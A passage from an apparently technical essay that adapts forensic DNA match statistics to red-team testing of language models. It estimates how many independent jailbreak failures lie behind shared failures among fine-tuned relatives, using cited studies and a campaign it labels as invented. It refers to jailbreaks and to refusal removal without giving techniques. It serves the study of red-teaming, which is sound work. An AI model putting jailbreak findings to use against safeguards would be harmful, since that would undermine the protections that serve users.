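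The largest of these studies, *Fitting the Balding–Nichols model to forensic databases* (Rohlfs, Aguiar and colleagues, 2015), shows that this assumption can badly distort an estimate. It compared 90,852 Brazilians at 20 loci, which made more than four billion pairs. When Rohlfs and colleagues treated every pair as members of one subpopulation, the best-fitting θ was 0.0000000005, or practically zero. Brazil does have subpopulations, but allele frequencies for the whole database already average over them, so pairs from the same group match more often than those frequencies suggest and pairs from different groups match less often. The correction can only raise the match probability, so the model fitted best with almost no correction. Rohlfs and colleagues then added a second parameter, the probability that two people come from different subpopulations, and the fit improved greatly.

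Even so, real pairs varied more in how much they shared than the improved model predicted. Three pairs matched at 13 loci and shared one allele at six more, although the model predicted almost no such pairs. The people involved had a surname in common. Rohlfs and colleagues stress that the usual formulas remain adequate for casework, where a slight overestimate is the aim.

A red team could easily repeat the mistake by fitting one relatedness value to all pairs of models on a public site. Most of those pairs would come from different lineages, so the average would be low and would greatly understate how much twenty descendants of the same base model have in common.

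### When one locus carries news about another

All these calculations correct each locus and then multiply across loci. Weir tested the multiplication on the Australian data, using every possible set of two, three, four and five loci. The product rule predicted too few matches in 33% of the pairs, 50% of the sets of three, 70% of the sets of four and 73% of the sets of five. Evidently, an error that is barely visible at one locus grows as loci are added.

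Laurie and Weir (2003), in *Dependency effects in multi-locus match probabilities*, trace the problem to finite populations, where individuals have different family histories. These differences make alleles at different loci dependent even when the loci are not physically linked. They showed that multiplying the separate match probabilities for two loci always underestimates the probability that two random people match at both.

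Suppose 1% of the pairs in a population are full siblings, who match at each locus with probability 0.305, and the rest are strangers, who match with probability 0.02. The average match probability at one locus is 0.0229, and squaring it gives 0.00052 for two loci. The true probability is 0.00133, two and a half times as high, of which siblings contribute 0.01 × 0.305², or 0.00093. Over ten loci, multiplying the averages gives a result nearly two billion times too small. The error arises because each match makes it more likely that the pair are siblings, which makes a match at the next locus more likely. Ordinary populations contain a far smaller share of sibling pairs, so geneticists can usually tolerate the error.

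The problem matters more as laboratories test more loci. *Population Genetic Issues for Forensic DNA Profiles*, a report to the US Justice Department by Weir, Buckleton and colleagues, describes work in which predictions became less conservative with every marker added. The effect was worse for newer methods that sequence each allele instead of measuring only its length. A larger θ can compensate. In Weir's Australian figures, the number of matches predicted with a θ of 0.01 was higher than the number observed for every set of five loci. Such a θ has to account for dependence between loci as well as shared ancestry.

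A red team that multiplies probabilities across prompts has the same problem. If two models have both failed on the first nine prompts, they are probably relatives or have had similar training, so a shared failure on the tenth should be no surprise.

### Profiles that pass down in one piece

In some parts of the genome, markers are so dependent on one another that multiplying their frequencies does not work. Most chromosomes come in pairs, and the two exchange segments before a parent passes one on. Most of the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to sons, does not exchange segments with another chromosome. A son therefore inherits his father's entire Y profile, usually 15 to 30 loci, except where a mutation has changed it. Mitochondrial DNA passes from mothers to their children in much the same way.

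Suppose a man has a Y profile of 27 loci, and that each of his alleles has a frequency of 20%. The product rule would give a match probability of about 10⁻¹⁹. Yet his brother will probably match, and so may his father, his uncles and a number of distant cousins who have never heard of him. As Andersen and Balding (2021), in *Assessing the Forensic Value of DNA Evidence from Y Chromosomes and Mitogenomes*, explain, what matters is how many generations separate the two men and how quickly the profile mutates. If each father-to-son step changes the profile with probability μ, two men separated by *g* steps match with probability of about

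(1 − μ)^*g*

This calculation ignores the rare case in which one mutation undoes another. For a 27-locus kit called Yfiler Plus, μ is 13.5%. Brothers are two steps apart, through their father, and have a 75% probability of matching. The probability falls to about 5% at 20 steps and to less than 0.1% at 50.

Nearly everyone who matches is therefore a relative in the male line, which makes population frequencies misleading. A man might have ten matching relatives in his home town. If the court considers the whole country instead of the town, the frequency of his profile falls sharply, but the ten relatives are still plausible suspects. Andersen and Balding (2017), in *How convincing is a matching Y-chromosome profile?*, propose that experts tell courts how many men are likely to match instead of giving a match probability for such profiles.

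To estimate that number, they simulated male lines over 250 generations. In the simplest version, each generation had 100,000 men, and each man's father was a random man from the previous generation. The founders had identical profiles, and each locus mutated at a rate estimated from real families, gaining or losing one repeat at a time. They treated the last three generations as alive, picked a man at random and counted the living men with his profile, including himself. They repeated this 500,000 times for each of 18 combinations of testing kit, population growth and inequality in how many sons men have. The table gives their results for a population of constant size with moderate inequality.

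| Kit | Loci | Chance of mutation per generation | Median number of matching men | 95% of counts are at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yfiler | 17 | 4.4% | 29 | 121 |
| PowerPlex Y23 | 23 | 8.3% | 15 | 62 |
| Yfiler Plus | 27 | 13.5% | 9 | 37 |

Making the population ten times larger did not change the results. With a growing population and the most unequal family sizes tried, the 95% figure for Yfiler Plus rose from 37 to 66, which is unlikely to change a juror's mind. If the profile was absent from a database of 1,000 randomly sampled men, the figure fell only from 37 to 36. The simulated databases broadly resembled real European ones, apart from a northern European collection in which Finns were heavily over-represented. *Correction* (Andersen and Balding, 2026) later replaced the figures for the number of father-to-son steps between matching men, but did not alter the counts in the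 table.

Other geneticists have kept a version of θ for Y profiles. They treat the profile as one allele with frequency *p* and calculate a match probability of θ + (1 − θ)*p*, where θ is roughly the chance that the other man is a close enough relative to match. American guidelines from 2014 suggest a θ of 0.00002 for the country's largest groups when using the 23-locus kit. Andersen and Balding object that the right value depends on how many of the suspect's male-line relatives are among the possible culprits, which differs from case to case. Real data support their view that matches are spread unevenly. Among the 31,011 Y profiles that Weir and colleagues discuss, many appear only once, but one set of 23 matching profiles came from Delhi and another of 16 from Burkina Faso. *A novel mathematical framework for pedigree-based calculation of Y-STR match probabilities* (2025) offers a compromise.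 It divides the possible culprits into the suspect's close male relatives, whose profiles it simulates from his family tree, and all other men, for whom it calculates an upper limit.

Mitochondrial profiles mutate much more slowly, roughly once in 70 generations, so hundreds of people typically share one. Most are such distant relatives of the suspect that they differ from the suspect in many other ways. Andersen and Balding accept that a database frequency, with some allowance for relatedness, may be good enough for these profiles.

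### Is a fine-tuned model more like a son's Y chromosome?

Fine-tuning resembles the inheritance of a Y chromosome much more than that of an ordinary DNA profile. In an ordinary profile, a child receives half of each parent's DNA in a fresh combination, so relatives can match at one locus and differ at the next. Two models fine-tuned from the same base model start with all of its weights, and so begin by agreeing on every prompt, much as two brothers both inherit their father's Y chromosome. No published study seems to have made this comparison, so what follows is an argument from analogy, with invented figures.

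If the analogy holds, a tester should treat a model's responses to a set of prompts as one inherited block. Suppose ten jailbreaks work on a base model and on two of its descendants. The descendants' ten agreements are not independent, because if neither descendant has changed since it was derived from the base model, they are as certain to agree on all ten jailbreaks as on one.

The formula for Y profiles also applies to AI models, at least for a single response. If each round of fine-tuning has a 10% chance of changing how a model responds to a particular jailbreak, two models each fine-tuned once from the same base model both keep the original response with probability 0.9², or 0.81. A tester can often read *g* from the models' public family tree, and could estimate the rate of change by running the same prompts on many base models and their descendants, as geneticists estimate mutation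 rates by comparing fathers with sons.

If 37 living men share a Yfiler Plus profile, they almost certainly all inherited it, and the count measures how far the profile has spread. Similarly, the number of descendant models that fail in the same way as their base model measures how far a flaw has spread.

The most serious of several differences between Y profiles and AI models is how changes arise. Mutations on the Y chromosome are random, and Andersen and Balding's simulation makes them equally likely in either direction. Developers fine-tune models for a purpose, often the same one as other developers. Dozens might deliberately remove a model's refusals, each introducing the same failure independently. Matches that arise independently may therefore be common between models. They are negligible with Yfiler Plus, for which the simulations never produced a match between descendants of different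 founders, even though all the founders started with the same profile. A shared failure is therefore weaker evidence of shared descent than a shared Y profile, unless the tester can show that the base model fails too.

Fine-tuning can also change many responses at once. Geneticists calculate the mutation rate of a whole Y profile by combining the rates of its loci, assuming that each locus mutates independently. One round of safety training might change the responses to thousands of prompts, while a round of training on medical records might change hardly any of them. A rate measured on one prompt would then not predict how much of the block survives.

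A model can also have more than one parent. Developers can merge two fine-tuned models, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. Merging differs from human inheritance because an averaged weight may equal neither parent's weight, whereas a child's allele is an intact copy from one parent. If both parents come from the same base model, the merged model has the base weights plus half of each parent's changes. A flaw in the base model therefore has a good chance of remaining, while a flaw that fine-tuning added to only one parent may weaken.

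Distillation, in which developers train one model to imitate another's outputs, is even harder to fit into the adjustment. A man inherits his Y profile from his father, but a distilled model can acquire its teacher's failures without inheriting any of its weights. A family tree that records only weights would show the two models as unrelated, and a tester relying on it would count one flaw as two that arose independently.

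## From a match probability to a count of independent failures

A red-team test that a model either fails or passes resembles a locus with two alleles. With "fail" and "pass" as the alleles, the Balding–Nichols sampling formula gives the probability that several descendants of one base model all fail the test, and further algebra converts that probability into a count of independent failures. The derivation is new, and its figures are invented, except those from a named study.

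### One result in place of two alleles

A person has two alleles at each locus, which is why forensic geneticists need separate formulas for homozygotes and heterozygotes. A model has only one result per test, so the sampling formula is enough on its own. (A language model may answer the same prompt differently on each attempt, but the tester can settle this with a rule, for example that a model fails if the attack works in at least half of ten attempts.)

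The lineage plays the part of the subpopulation. The failure rate *p* is the proportion of models in the reference population that fail the test, and θ is the probability that two descendants of one base model have the same result by descent, relative to that population. If a tester has tried *n* descendants and *m* of them failed, the next one fails with probability

(*m*θ + (1 − θ)*p*) / (1 + (*n* − 1)θ)

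Suppose 10% of models fail a test and θ is 0.4. The first descendant fails with probability 0.1. If it does, the second fails with probability 0.46. After two, three and four failures in a row, the next model fails with probability 0.61, 0.70 and 0.75. The chance that five siblings all fail is the product of these five probabilities, 0.015. The product rule gives 0.1⁵, or 0.00001, which is about 1,500 times too small. As θ approaches 1, the chance that all five fail approaches 0.1, because all five results then depend on a single inherited flaw. Balding points out the same limit for four copies of an allele.

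Relatedness also raises the probability that every model passes, from 0.59 for five independent models to 0.76 for five siblings. The average number of failures is 0.5 in both cases, but siblings more often all pass or all fail.

The jump from 0.1 to 0.46 after one failure is this large because, as with alleles, the first failure is evidence that the tester has picked a lineage in which failures are common.

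The formula assumes that every pair of descendants is equally related, which is often untrue. Quantized copies, for instance, probably match one another far more often than heavily fine-tuned siblings do. The formula also covers only one test at a time. Testers should not multiply its results across prompts, because descendants inherit their responses to different prompts together.

### What twenty relatives are worth

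To count failures, we score each failure as 1 and each pass as 0. Two descendants both fail with probability *p*(θ + (1 − θ)*p*), which equals *p*² + θ*p*(1 − *p*). Independent models would both fail with probability *p*². The difference, θ*p*(1 − *p*), is the covariance of the two descendants' results. Dividing it by the variance of a single result, *p*(1 − *p*), gives θ, so θ is also the correlation between their results.

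Now suppose the tester uses the proportion of failures among *n* descendants to estimate the failure rate of models in general. With independent models, the variance of that proportion would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With relatives, every pair adds its covariance, and the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)θ. The *n* relatives therefore estimate the failure rate only as precisely as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)θ)

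independent models. Survey statisticians have used this effective number since Leslie Kish set it out in 1965, for surveys that interview several people in the same place and so hear similar answers. They call the factor in the denominator the design effect.

At θ = 0.4, five siblings count as 1.9 models and twenty as 2.3. No number of siblings can count as more than 1/θ, or 2.5. This limit applies to each lineage separately, so a tester choosing twenty models gets a higher count by spreading them across lineages. Four models from each of five lineages count as 9.1, and one from each of twenty lineages counts as twenty.

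The formulas so far all come from the beta-binomial distribution. Each lineage has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean *p* and variance θ*p*(1 − *p*), and its descendants fail independently at that rate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) uses the same distribution for one model answering one question repeatedly. The distribution's spread is set there by Cowell's φ = (1 − θ)/θ, with the correlation between repeated answers in place of θ.

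In this analogy, repeated attempts on one model are the closest relatives. Zhang and Martinez had each of seven open models judge ten times per item whether a proposed answer agreed with a reference answer. On the items split evenly between right and wrong answers, the correlations between a model's repeated judgments ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. By these figures, a red team that reruns an attack ten times on one model and reports ten findings has the equivalent of one or two independent findings.

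A study of models from different developers can be used to check the shape of the beta-binomial distribution. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were related in meaning, and counted an error whenever a model disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives an effective number of 2.18 by Kish's formula. Kohli did not fit a beta-binomial distribution, but the published averages are enough to fit one. With an error rate of 32.5% and a correlation of 0.391, the distribution predicts that all nine models are wrong on 47 items and none on 288. The actual counts were 51 and 290. Independent errors would give predictions of 0.04 and 29.

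That correlation of 0.391 doesn't isolate kinship, though, because in Kohli's data each item, rather than each lineage, has its own error rate. It includes every reason models might get the same sentence wrong. Difficulty for humans explains little of it, since the average correlation fell to 0.06 when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent. Shared training data might explain more, as might habits common to all current models. To isolate the effect of descent, a tester has to compare related models with unrelated ones on the same test.

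A single correlation may also be too few to describe how models' answers depend on each other. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026) had five models decide whether each of 63,529 Linux packages was relevant to cryptography. The correlation was about 0.52, which makes the five models equivalent to 1.6 independent ones and limits the equivalent to about two, however many models are added. They then compared the number of "yes" votes per package with two distributions. The binomial, which assumes independence, had a misfit statistic of 612,668. The beta-binomial, which adds one correlation, reduced it to 768, but any value above about 14 was enough to reject the fit. With so many packages, even a small discrepancy would lead to rejection, so the result doesn't rule out the beta-binomial as an approximation.

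### Counting draws from an urn

The effective number measures precision. A tester might also want to know how many separate events lie behind twenty results, and can use θ to work this out with the Hoppe urn, a model from population genetics that *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes. The urn starts with a single black ball of weight φ = (1 − θ)/θ, and every coloured ball added later has a weight of one. At each step somebody draws a ball, with heavier balls more likely to be drawn. If it is black, they return it along with a ball of a new colour. If it is coloured, they return it along with another of the same colour.

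Each coloured ball stands for a model and each colour for one independent draw from the reference population, whose result all models of that colour share by descent. When the urn holds *i* coloured balls, the next one has a new colour with probability φ/(φ + *i*). The expected number of independent draws among *n* models is therefore the sum, for *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, of

(1 − θ) / (1 − θ + *i*θ)

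With θ = 0.4, the first five terms are 1, 0.6, 0.43, 0.33 and 0.27, which sum to 2.6 draws for five siblings. For twenty siblings the sum is 4.5, and the twentieth model has only a 7% chance of being a new draw. *Combinatorial Identities via Two Urn Models* (2013) notes that whether one ball starts a new colour is independent of whether any other does, which makes the spread easy to calculate. The standard deviation for twenty siblings is 1.6, so a typical sample contains between three and six draws.

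The urn also reproduces the match probability. The Ewens sampling formula, from population genetics, describes how the colours divide up. It gives the chances that five siblings represent one, two, three, four or five independent draws as 11%, 35%, 36%, 16% and 2%. If there are *k* draws, all five models fail with probability 0.1 to the power *k*. The average of these probabilities, weighted by the chance of each *k*, is 0.015, as before. Nearly three-quarters of that comes from the 11% of cases with only one draw.

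The two counts drift apart as the number of siblings grows.

| Siblings tested (θ = 0.4) | Effective number (Kish) | Expected independent draws (Hoppe urn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 10.3 |

The number of draws and the effective number differ because the first includes every draw once, while the second depends on how many models share each draw. Suppose twenty models represent five draws, which account for 12, 5, 1, 1 and 1 of the models. If the first draw is a failure, the observed failure rate is at least 60% whatever the other four are, so the sample is much less informative than five separate models would be. Its precision depends on the chance that two models picked at random, possibly the same one twice, share a draw. That chance is (12² + 5² + 1 + 1 + 1)/20², or 0.43, and its reciprocal is 2.3. In general,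 the effective number is the reciprocal of the average of that chance over all possible outcomes of the urn. New draws keep appearing as the tester adds siblings, but each one affects a smaller share of the sample.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found a similar gap in real data. They had 32 models label items from three language tasks and compared the panel with people labelling the same items. The panel was equivalent to between 2.3 and 3.8 people in how closely its votes reproduced the spread of human opinion, and to between 4.2 and 6.5 in how varied its errors were. When only right and wrong answers were counted, it was equivalent to about two independent votes. More varied errors also do not guarantee more information. In a four-judge panel they constructed, the errors became 14% more varied while the squared error in reproducing human opinion rose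 by 25%.

The equivalent number of independent models depends on the question. If twenty independent models all pass a test, the tester can rule out a general failure rate above 14% with 95% confidence. If the twenty are siblings with θ = 0.4, the tester can rule out only rates above 56%. About 3.6 independent passes would give the same limit, a count between the 2.3 and the 4.5.

The 2.3 and the 4.5 both include models that pass, so neither is a number of failures. To count the independent origins behind *m* siblings that all fail, the tester replaces φ in the urn with φ*p*, which gives the sum, for *i* from 0 to *m* − 1, of φ*p*/(φ*p* + *i*). If the failure rate *p* is 10%, twenty failing siblings represent only 1.5 independent origins on average. An uncommon failure seldom arises twice in the same lineage, so if every sibling has it, they probably all inherited it.

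Geneticists already use the Ewens formula to count origins. *Soft Sweeps II* (Pennings and Hermisson, 2006) studies beneficial alleles that enter a population repeatedly, by mutation or migration, while natural selection is spreading them. The probability that two copies of such an allele share an origin is about 1/(1 + Θ), where Θ is twice the population size times the mutation rate. Setting this probability equal to θ gives Θ = φ. *Soft Sweeps II* cites a malaria parasite in which one form of drug resistance seems to have arisen three separate times in Africa.

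Pennings and Hermisson compared the formula with simulations of 500,000 individuals and found that the strength of selection hardly affected the number of origins, provided the allele had spread quickly and recently. This is somewhat reassuring for applying the formula to AI, where developers often select for a trait on purpose, for instance by removing a model's refusals.

Kish's formula uses only the average correlation between pairs, but the number of independent draws depends on the whole family tree, so the urn can give the wrong count. The urn assumes a long family history in which lines of descent merge one after another, whereas twenty models fine-tuned directly from one base model form a star-shaped tree. Suppose each model keeps the base model's result with probability 0.632 and otherwise gets a fresh draw from the reference population. Two models then both keep it with probability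 0.4, so θ and the effective number are unchanged. But the expected number of independent draws is 8.4 instead of the urn's 4.5, because about seven of the twenty models have replaced the original result separately. Testers who know the tree should use it to count draws, and should also test the base model.

### A campaign with three lineages

In the invented campaign below, a red team tests four descendants from each of three lineages with six attacks, each exposing a different failure mode. The table shows how many of the four models in each lineage failed.

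| Failure mode | Lineage A | Lineage B | Lineage C | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The 28 findings fall into six failure modes. If the testers count each mode once for every lineage in which it appears, they get a count of ten.

To estimate θ, the testers compare how often models match within lineages and between them, as geneticists do for populations. Two models match on an attack if both fail or both pass. Each lineage contains six pairs of models, so three lineages and six attacks make 108 comparisons, of which 92 are matches. Between lineages there are 48 pairs and 288 comparisons, with 166 matches. The proportions are 0.852 and 0.576, and

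θ = (0.852 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576) = 0.65

The four models in a lineage then count as 4/(1 + 3 × 0.65), or 1.36, and all twelve count as about four. Putting *n* = 12 into Kish's formula would give 1.5, which is wrong because it treats the three lineages as one.

The "about four" is a count of models. To count independent failures, the testers can use the urn's count of origins. Models failed 28 of 72 tests, or 39%. At that rate, four failing siblings represent 1.33 independent origins on average, three represent 1.27 and two represent 1.17. Adding these up over the table gives about 12 origins for the 28 failures, or 13 if each mode has its own failure rate. The total is more than ten because the method allows for the same failure arising twice in one lineage.

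Running the attacks on the three base models would give better evidence than either count. If base model A fails attack 1, its four descendants almost certainly inherited the flaw. If all three base models pass attack 5, the three findings arose separately.

#### The flaw that every model shares

Failure mode 2 is the most widespread in the campaign, yet it has no effect on θ. Without it, there are 74 matches in 90 comparisons within lineages and 118 in 240 between them, and θ is still 0.65. The reason is clearer if the estimator is written in terms of mismatches:

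θ = 1 − (mismatches within, as a proportion) / (mismatches between, as a proportion)

A flaw that all twelve models share produces no mismatches. Removing it shrinks both sets of comparisons by a sixth but doesn't change the ratio. An attack that every model resists has no effect either, so testers can't change θ by adding easy attacks to the test suite.

This limitation is serious, however, when the models share a flaw. Three developers' base models may have picked up the flaw from the same web pages during training, or it may have arisen independently in each. Both histories produce the row 4, 4, 4. They also give the same θ, because lineages A, B and C are the reference population and the estimator treats agreement between them as background.

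The flaw becomes visible when the team adds a lineage without it. If the team tests four models from a fourth lineage, D, and they pass everything, θ rises to 0.73. Leaving out mode 2 would now reduce θ to 0.66. The twelve original models have not changed, but they are now being compared with models that lack the flaw they share. The Inuit value of θ rose for the same reason when geneticists measured it relative to the world population.

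#### Why θ cannot give the number of failure modes

Choosing the right θ can make the effective number equal the number of failure modes, but the match is a coincidence. With twelve models in three lineages, a θ of 1/3 makes the effective number exactly six, the same as the number of modes. Suppose the testers then decide that each attack exposes one failure mode in English and another in French, and every model gives the same result in both languages. The table now has twelve rows, with each original row appearing twice. The proportions of matches don't change, so θ is still 0.65 and the models still count as about four, even though the number of modes has doubled.

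The effective number for this campaign must lie between three, when θ is 1, and twelve, when θ is 0. The number of failure modes could be one or a thousand, depending on how many attacks the team tries and how finely it divides them. A formula for how often models match on a given attack can't determine that number. It also can't estimate how many failure modes no attack has yet exposed, because those estimates depend on how many modes have turned up only once or twice.

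Genetics has an equivalent distinction. In *Soft Sweeps III*, Pennings and Hermisson (2006) count the independent origins of a beneficial allele from the stretch of DNA around each copy. Two copies with separate origins can sit in identical stretches, so there may be fewer distinct stretches than origins. They need a second Ewens formula, with its own parameter, to relate the two numbers. A red team would similarly need a separate rule for deciding when two origins have produced the same kind of failure.

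#### One θ for six different failures

The value of 0.65 averages over modes that behave very differently. θ calculated for each mode separately is 1 for modes 1 and 4, which affect a whole lineage and no other models. It is 0.67 for mode 3 and 0.33 for mode 6. It is −0.33 for mode 5, because models from the same lineage match less often than models from different lineages. It is undefined for mode 2, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. The twelve models could therefore count as three or, if the testers treat a negative θ as zero, as twelve, depending on the mode.

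θ probably differs from one failure to another. A base model may pass on a weakness that fine-tuning rarely touches, while another failure may appear only when a developer's own data introduces it. A single average θ understates how much the first kind is inherited and overstates it for the second. A separate θ for each failure would be better in principle, but each estimate would rest on one row of the table, which is very little data. A compromise is to estimate one θ for failures that the base model also has and another for the rest.

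Forensic geneticists choose a high θ to be cautious. For a red team, whether a high θ is cautious depends on how the result will be used. It keeps testers from reading too much into twenty passes or reporting 28 failures as independent. But it is risky when an engineer is deciding how many repairs to make, because it could lead the engineer to expect one repair to fix several models when each may need its own.

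#### How uncertain the estimate is

The data cover 12 models and 72 results, but the precision of the θ estimate depends mainly on the number of lineages, which is only three. Leaving out lineage A, B or C gives θ values of 0.56, 0.59 and 0.76, respectively. A standard leave-one-out calculation from these values gives a standard error of 0.13. With so few lineages, a 95% interval for θ runs from about 0.1 to beyond 1, and the effective number could be anything from three to nine.

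The estimate of θ also depends on which attacks the team used. Without attack 5, which succeeded against one model in each lineage, θ would be 0.82. Testing more attacks would reduce this part of the uncertainty, but not the part that comes from having only three lineages.

If the testers also take the failure rate from other people's tests, they need to allow for the size of that sample. Cowell shows that, for two alleles, estimating allele frequencies from a database of *s* alleles has the same effect as raising θ to θ + (1 − θ)/(*s* + 1). For two models and a failure rate measured on ten unrelated ones, that raises θ from 0.65 to 0.68. This change is small compared with the uncertainty from having only three lineages. A fifth descendant of A would do little to reduce that uncertainty, but a fourth lineage would double the pairs of lineages the team can compare, from three to six.

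## Experiments on models with a known common ancestor

The θ of 0.65 in the three-lineage campaign came from invented results. Researchers who train the models themselves can measure real values of θ, because they know exactly when the training of two models diverged and what each model learned afterwards.

### Copies that part during training

The most direct measurement comes from Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained small models in six sizes, from 0.8 million to 170 million parameters, to predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. At four points during each model's training, they made a copy, which then saw the remaining text in a different order. After training, they compared the disagreement between the original and each copy with the disagreement between the original and a model trained separately from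 a different random start.

To measure disagreement, they pooled the two models' predictions by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, then calculated how far each model was from the pool on average. The result is zero if the models always predict alike.

The longer two models had trained as one, the less they disagreed. If they shared the first *b* bytes of a training run of *T* bytes, the proportion of disagreement lost, compared with separately trained models, was about

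0.857 × (*b*/*T*)^0.445

Sharing a tenth of the training reduces disagreement between models by 31%, and sharing half reduces it by 63%. Ravanbakhsh and his co-workers also froze each model 62.5% of the way through training and trained pairs of low-rank adapters on the remaining text. These pairs disagreed a quarter to half as much as models that split at the same point but had all their weights trained.

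The proportion lost has the same form as θ. In the campaign, θ was one minus the mismatch rate within lineages divided by the mismatch rate between them. Here it is

θ = 1 − (disagreement between relatives) / (disagreement between separately trained models)

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues do not mention θ, so this reading and the counts below are new. Both rely on the paper's approximation that the measure of disagreement behaves like a variance when two predictions are close. Suppose predictions vary between training runs, and a fraction θ of that variance comes from the training that two relatives share. The relatives agree on that part, so only the remaining 1 − θ of the variance can make their predictions differ. The fraction of disagreement lost, θ, is then also the correlation between their predictions, which is the correlation used in Kish's formula.

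The table gives the range of results across model sizes, and what the formula makes of twenty such relatives.

| Training shared | Weights free to change afterwards | Disagreement lost (θ) | Twenty models count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All | 0 to 0.10 | 7 to 20 |
| 2.5% | All | 0.03 to 0.17 | 5 to 13 |
| 12.5% | All | 0.28 to 0.34 | 2.7 to 3.2 |
| 62.5% | All | 0.62 to 0.75 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| 62.5% | Adapter only | 0.82 to 0.91 | 1.1 to 1.2 |

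(In the smallest size, the earliest copy disagreed with the original slightly more than a separately trained model did. The table treats that as zero.)

If these values held for red-team results, testing twenty adapters on one base model would be worth barely more than testing one. They may well not hold, because red teams test models thousands of times larger and θ seems to change with size. For the latest copies with all weights free, θ fell from 0.75 in the second-smallest size to 0.62 in the largest, because separately trained models agreed more at larger sizes while the late copies' disagreement hardly shrank. Each size had only one parent model, so the trend is uncertain.

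The law also doesn't extend to ordinary fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model shares nearly all its training with its base model, so *b*/*T* is close to 1. At exactly 1, the law gives a 0.857 loss of disagreement, but two identical models should lose all of it. The copies also saw the same remaining text as their parents, only in a different order. Developers fine-tune on different datasets, which could make sibling models differ more than reordering does.

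The size of a change in a model's predictions also doesn't show whether its failures have changed. If fine-tuning lowers a model's chance of refusing a request from 55% to 45%, its predictions have barely changed, but a tester who goes by the majority of attempts will now record a failure. A large change in how the model writes poetry might not alter any test result.

Disagreement also measures only part of the models' error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the average model's avoidable error into two parts: the disagreement, which pooling removes, and the error that remains in the pooled prediction. Comparing the models with one another cannot reveal the second part. The adapters agreed more closely than any other pairs, yet at every size their pooled prediction was worse than that of a single model with all its weights free. A θ near 1 therefore does not show whether the models are right.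 In the invented campaign, too, θ did not respond to the flaw that all twelve models shared.

Lowering θ does not necessarily add information. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded a late copy for disagreeing with its parent. At the second-smallest model size, the pair's disagreement rose from 25% to 67% of the level for separately trained models. By Kish's formula, twenty such models would count as 2.8 independent models instead of 1.3. But the copy also became a worse predictor, so the error of the pair's pooled prediction fell by only 3% of the gap between an ordinary late pair and a separately trained pair. A tester who picks odd models to make a sample look diverse could also lower θ while gaining little information.

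The correlation between the final weights of parent and copy ranged from 0.365 to 0.575 when they had shared 0.5% of their training, and from 0.937 to 0.974 when they had shared 62.5%. Comparing weights could therefore help test whether two models are related when their ancestry isn't recorded. Weights predict behaviour less well, since the copies made earliest in training had weights clearly correlated with their parents' but still disagreed with them almost as much as separately trained models did.

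### Fine-tunes of public base models

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) studied fine-tuning. They work for insurers, who have reason to worry about many models erring at once. They fine-tuned eight image models and eight language models (2 to 8 billion parameters) on four datasets each, producing 64 fine-tuned models. Each image model was given one small trainable layer and 2,000 training pictures. The language models were given adapters and 300 training examples for each category they had to recognise.

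For each pair of datasets, they then checked whether the base models with low error rates on one also had low error rates on the other. This was true for images, where models built on two versions of a network called VGG made fewer errors than those built on two versions of another, ResNet, both at recognising handwritten digits and at classifying satellite photographs. For text, error rates on two financial datasets and one of emotions in tweets rose and fell together across base models, while error rates for sorting news by topic followed the pattern less closely.

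This is evidence that the quality of a base model carries over to its descendants, but not that the descendants make the same mistakes. A digit reader and a satellite-image classifier have no test items in common. Even on the same test, two models could each be wrong 10% of the time and never on the same item. Each correlation is also based on only eight base models, and with eight points a coefficient below about 0.71 is not significantly different from zero at the 5% level.

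Another part of the study compared errors item by item, but between models from different lineages. The eight language models, all fine-tuned on the same financial news, tended to misclassify the same items. An estimate of θ has to subtract this background agreement. Completing the estimate would require testing several descendants of each base model in the same way.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) came close to that design in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets of instructions with example answers, using three random seeds for each pairing and producing twelve models. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in a question pulls the answer towards it. Each bias score ran from −1 to 1 and compared a model's answers to neutral and loaded versions of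 the same question.

Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space. The average distance was 1.183 between models with the same base and 1.327 between models with different bases. It was 1.235 between models with the same instruction data and 1.282 between models with different instruction data, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found the same pattern in models that other people had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral.

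These distances give a rough θ, though Itzhak and his co-authors did not calculate one. Squared distances behave like variances, so θ can be estimated as one minus the ratio of the squares, which is about 0.2 for a shared base and 0.07 for shared instruction data. With a θ of 0.2, twenty descendants of one base model would count as about four independent models, compared with barely more than one for the byte-level adapters.

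Several things could explain the gap. Instruction data changes how a model answers far more than additional training on the same text does. The bias scores were also noisy, with some close to zero for one seed and much higher for another. Noise lowers θ because it adds to the distance between all models, related or not. The estimate also comes from only two lineages. Still, it is plausible that the same lineage has a high θ for predicting text and a low one for biases. If so, a tester cannot use a value measured on a different behaviour.

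Tan and colleagues (December 2025) and Angell and colleagues (June 2025) found that harmful prompts succeed more often on a base model's descendants than on unrelated models. This suggests that θ is positive for attacks, but does not give its value.

### Failures the base model does not show

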